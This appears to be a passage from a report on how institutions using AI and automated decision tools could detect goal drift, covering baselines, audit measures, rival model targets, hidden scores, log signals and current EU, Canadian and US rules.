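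Institutions could still change in similar ways without influencing one another if they relied on the same suppliers. Applicants screened by one vendor's hiring models at several employers were rejected by all of them more often than chance would explain. By late 2025, according to Chin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied about 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces. Buying from different suppliers may not reduce the similarity much. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a finding that errors in chemistry and physics by leading models from four providers had correlations above 0.8. Similar errors do not prove that the institutions using these models will adopt similar goals, but they make it less safe to assume that changes in different institutions will cancel out.

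## How goal drift could be detected

Few institutions check for goal drift, so it is hard to say how often it happens. A benefits office could check itself using at least six methods. Researchers have used several of these to find gaming, poor proxies or inflated scores, but nobody has validated any of them for detecting goal drift.

### Recording the goal before buying the tool

The cheapest method has to begin before an office installs the AI system. The office writes down its goals and, because such statements are vague, also records the staff hours and money it spends on each task, the targets managers have to meet and the reasons for recent promotions. It also helps to ask managers which work they would cut first if they lost a tenth of their staff, since a list of goals doesn't show this. An outside auditor keeps a dated copy. A year or two later, someone collects the same information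 again and searches the meeting minutes for decisions that explain any differences.

Suppose the office used to spend 40 percent of its hours helping people make claims and 40 percent reviewing files. Two years after buying a review tool, it spends 20 percent on helping and 60 percent on reviewing, it helps half as many people, and its minutes record no decision to help fewer. That would be good evidence of drift, unless fewer people needed help.

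Hours alone can be misleading, because a faster tool lets the office complete more reviews in less time. The comparison should therefore also count finished work and, ideally, include a similar office that never bought the tool.

People who suspect drift tend to find it in old documents. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) guarded against a similar bias when they searched for unnoticed changes in American school tests that might explain odd results. They mixed the suspicious cases with ordinary ones and reviewed the records without knowing which were which. They found a few real changes, all among the suspicious cases. People reviewing an institution's old documents could similarly work from copies with the dates removed.

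### Keeping an audit measure

American schools have long experience with audit measures. States judge schools by their own tests, while the federal government runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students in each state and matters much less to schools. If students have learned more, their scores should rise on both. When gains on the state test outpace gains on NAEP, researchers call it *test-score inflation*. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

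Suppose the average score on a state's test rises by 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the old distribution to about the 66th percentile. The average on the audit test rises by only 0.10, which would move the same student to about the 54th. The remaining 0.30, three-quarters of the gain, does not carry over to the audit test.

Real gaps are usually smaller. reardon and colleagues compared state and NAEP results from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years, and found that state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. At that rate, the gap would reach 0.25 standard deviations after a decade.

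An audit measure can be too imprecise to show such a gap. NAEP's typical error in measuring one state's two-year change is also nearly 0.05, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Comparing results over a longer period would help, but states often change their tests. In 36 percent of the cases reardon and colleagues considered, a state's results from two years apart were not comparable.

A gap can also have more than one cause. Teachers may have coached students for the state test or, as the state wanted, taught material that only that test covers. Some of the gap could come from cheating. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay critical of this research, calls the evidence that high stakes cause inflation "less than abundant" and objects to researchers who rule out cheating. Daniel Koretz, a leading researcher on score inflation, wrote in 2020 that the field had "done little" to develop anything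 more informative than separate audit tests, according to the Nonpartisan Education Review, which disputes his view.

The rewarded measure is still worth keeping. When Reardon and colleagues combined state results with NAEP results, their typical error in estimating a state's progress on NAEP fell from 0.047 to 0.027.

A benefits office could use follow-up calls to claimants to check its count of completed cases, much as NAEP is used to check gains on state tests. A rise in completed cases without a rise in correct payments would be evidence of goal drift only if managers saw both results and kept rewarding the number of completed cases.

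### Comparing rival targets

If an institution uses a learned model, researchers can train a second model on a different target variable and see whom it selects, as they did with US tax returns. They need records of several outcomes for the same people, including people the original model did not select.

The best-known example is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial model that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply models of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

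The model's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs. This choice was not unreasonable, because insurance records already contained those costs, sicker patients tend to cost more, and the programme aimed partly to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

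Yet the model predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty made care harder to get and that distrust or discrimination may also have contributed. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the developer had left race out of the data.

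To show the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation did not change the model's target.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the target by training three new models. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third, the health model, predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The 3 percent of patients ranked highest by the total cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for the health model's top 3 percent. But Black patients made up 14.1 percent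 of the cost model's top group and 26.7 percent of the health model's. The researchers then worked with the original model's developer on a target that combined health and costs. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84 percent.

The study shows that a proxy can score very well on its own measure and still serve the stated purpose badly. It doesn't show goal drift, because it has no record of which patients hospitals chose before they used the model. Comparing targets would point to drift if staff had previously chosen patients much as the health model does, and the hospital had then moved towards expensive patients without deciding to.

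The rival target may mislead too. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed to help data scientists construct a target variable, since most tools come into use after someone has chosen it.

### Hiding the score from some staff

An institution can send one random sample of cases to experienced staff who see the model's score and another to experienced staff who don't. If the two groups decide differently, the score is probably the reason. Both samples need to include cases the model would reject. MultiCo, a consumer-goods company that screened graduates with games, learned something about its scores only because some candidates had bypassed them by accident.

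Comparing staff who see a model's score with staff who don't shows how much the score influences decisions, and repeating the comparison over time could reveal drift. Suppose staff who don't see the score accept 30 percent of complicated cases in both the first and third years. Staff who see it accept 25 percent in the first year and 15 percent in the third. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15, which suggests that the office is gradually giving up complicated cases because of the score.

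Detecting such a change takes many cases. With 400 cases in each group each year, 1,600 in all, the margin of error on the 10-point growth is about 8 points. With 100 in each group each year, it is about 17 points, so the office could not tell the growth from chance.

The gap between decisions made with and without the model's score can disappear because both groups of staff have drifted. Staff who have worked with scores for years may apply the model's standards even when they cannot see the score, and newer staff may never have worked any other way. Staff can also share a bias that the model lacks. The institution therefore needs to track what happened to the people in both samples rather than assume that staff who did not see the score were right.

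### Lowering a target to see what disappears

An institution that rewards people for meeting a numerical target can test for goal drift by lowering or suspending the target in some randomly chosen branches and keeping it in the others. It needs records of what people did as well as how much, and an audit measure of how well the institution is serving its purpose. If activity falls where the target was relaxed but the audit measure holds steady, the target was mostly producing activity that didn't serve that purpose.

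The medical-device company unintentionally ran something close to this test when it halved its quota for AI queries. About 90 percent of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Gong and colleagues describe such an adjustment as a way to diagnose what the stronger pressure had sustained.

If staff keep doing the same work after a target is suspended, the work may be useful, or it may have become a habit. In experiments on surrogation, people kept favouring a measure after their pay stopped depending on it. Staff may also carry on as before because they expect the target to return. A short trial can also miss slow damage. If an agency suspended its target for safety inspections, accidents might not increase for years.

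The strongest sign of drift, as with an audit measure, would be managers restoring the old target even after learning that most of the lost activity was filler.

### Watching the logs

Computer logs can show warning signs without an experiment. The easiest to spot is *bunching*, where far more people hit a target exactly than land just above or below it. Some work naturally comes in round numbers, so it helps to check whether the bunching moves when the target changes. At the medical-device company, it shifted from 200 queries towards 100 when a branch adopted the lower quota.

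Bunching shows that people are working to a target, but not what their managers want. Falling numbers of overrides and appeals might reveal more, because they could mean that people no longer question the software. They are also harder to interpret. Suppose staff overrule a score only when it is wrong:

| | Scores that are wrong | Wrong scores that staff catch | Override rate | Wrong scores left standing |
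|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| Later, with a better model | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Later, with less checking | 10% | 30% | 3% | 7% |

The override rate halves in both later cases, but the remaining errors are more than three times as common in one as in the other. To tell the two cases apart, the office could have people thoroughly recheck a random sample, or plant a few wrong scores in test files and count how many of them staff catch. Appeals pose the same problem, as Facebook's 2020 figures showed.

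Nobody records the work most at risk, so it is the hardest to track through logs. To find out whether home visits or long telephone calls are disappearing, an office could check old calendars and rosters, or ask a random sample of staff to keep a diary for one week each year. A decline would suggest drift if people still needed the work and nobody had decided to reduce it. It could also mean that the software had made some visits unnecessary.

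### Two proposals and the evidence behind them

*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) proposes watching for many of these signs together. In its example, a public agency gives caseworkers a risk score as advice. Following the score is quicker than contesting it, so caseworkers override it less often. Appeals decline, and managers move staff from reviewing decisions to processing cases. The agency then retrains the model on records that its scores have shaped. Each step seems sensible, but in the end nobody can effectively challenge a decision.

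Basir represents the agency as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Tokens might stand for reviewers, or for how heavily the agency relies on the score. The agency lists the arrangements of tokens it must never reach, and the system counts as responsible only if

Reach(*N*, *M*₀) ∩ *B* = ∅

where *N* is the net, *M*₀ is the starting arrangement, Reach(*N*, *M*₀) is every arrangement the rules allow from there, and *B* is the forbidden set. Suppose an office has five reviewers, may move one to other work after each quiet year, and must never have fewer than two. It could break that limit after four quiet years. If it may move a reviewer only while it has at least three, it can never break the limit.

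This is a useful way to find rules that permit a slow decline. Basir also argues that if a forbidden state is reachable, neither better objectives nor later oversight can guarantee that the system will avoid it. That standard is demanding, because an agency with a 1 percent chance each year of reaching such a state still has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding it for ten years.

Basir's paper does not test any of this on a real agency. Its examples are hypothetical, and it gives no method for deciding how many tokens represent too much reliance. A decline in overrides and appeals is a plausible sign of drift, but the paper does not measure how often such a decline precedes drift.

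*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) offers some data. The title refers to ministers in imperial China who gained power by controlling which documents the emperors saw. Niu argues that AI could give similar power to whoever controls the systems that select evidence and draft decisions. Efficient digital administrations might then absorb their failures before the public hears of them.

Niu tested part of this idea on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online public services rose by 0.1 on the United Nations' scale of 0 to 1, the chance that a public database would record any AI incident there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. This result was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second model's result was significant at that level, but the model used only 48 observations from six countries.

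Even a firm result would have two possible explanations, because a country with few reported incidents may have few incidents or may leave many unreported. Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish between them, and mentions Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as harms that grew for years in highly digitised administrations. The study measures publicly reported incidents and does not examine whether any agency's goal changed.

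Some of Niu's remedies would create better evidence of drift. One is to log the documents a system found but left out of a case file, with the reason for each omission. Another is to give the final say over a system's release to a team that does not depend on the system's performance figures, and to record the team's refusals. If the team never refused a release, an outsider would have reason to ask why. Niu has not tested these remedies either.

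### What the law requires

Several governments require institutions to assess automated systems before using them. In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk uses. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what the risks are and how humans will oversee it, and update the assessment when these change. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

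A private employer like MultiCo would not normally have to carry out this assessment. A scheme like Robodebt might also be exempt, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The Act will also require institutions to keep a high-risk system's logs, but the minimum period is six months, which is too short to reveal a change that takes years.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers fixed rules as well as learned models, requires departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using a system and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. In the assessment, the team gives its reasons for automating, such as a backlog or lower costs, which would give a later investigator part of a baseline. But a department could move staff away from all the work the system does not do without changing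 the system itself, so the update rule might never apply.

The US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 to assess "high-impact" AI before using it. The assessment must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. Agencies must also keep monitoring the system afterwards, so they could compare the expected benefit with the actual one. The guidance does not cover state agencies, such as the one that ran Michigan's fraud system.

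The Netherlands keeps a public register of government algorithms. Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model, Smart Check, recorded the questions the city would ask after the pilot. A register can preserve a record of a system's earlier purpose if agencies archive old entries instead of overwriting them.

None of these rules requires an institution to check whether its goal has changed since it began using a system. Their questions are mostly about the system and the people it affects. Regulators could add a question to the updates about which work has shrunk since the institution adopted the system and who decided that it should.

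### Missing baselines, open decisions and new targets

Most institutions that already use automated tools never recorded a baseline of their earlier goals. An investigator can reconstruct one from old budgets, job descriptions and targets, but these cover only the work somebody chose to count. Former staff can describe the rest, though they may remember the past too favorably. Sometimes nobody can establish what the earlier goal was.

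A legitimate change of goal can also look like drift in every measurement, because staff hours will shift to different work and results on the old audit measure may get worse. An investigator therefore has to find the decision to change the goal and check what the people who made it knew. Formal approval doesn't show that they understood the change. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, for example, from a proposal that left out income averaging.

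Detection measures can become targets as well. If regulators treated it as a warning sign when staff rarely overruled an AI system's scores, managers could tell staff to overrule one score in twenty. Follow-up calls would lose their value if an office knew which claimants would get one and gave them better service. An outside body could choose the samples and change the measures without notice, but each change would make slow trends harder to see by breaking the record, as happens when states replace their school tests. Running the old and new measures together for a year would reduce that problem but cost more.

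Validating any of these methods would require a set of institutions where later inquiries had established whether the goal drifted. Analysts who did not know the outcomes would apply the method to the records available at the time, and researchers would count the missed cases and false alarms. Robodebt is so well known that analysts would probably already know the outcome, and few other agencies have had to open their files so completely. Until more do, an institution that wants to check itself would do best to combine methods that fail in different ways, such as a dated baseline and an audit measure run by outsiders.
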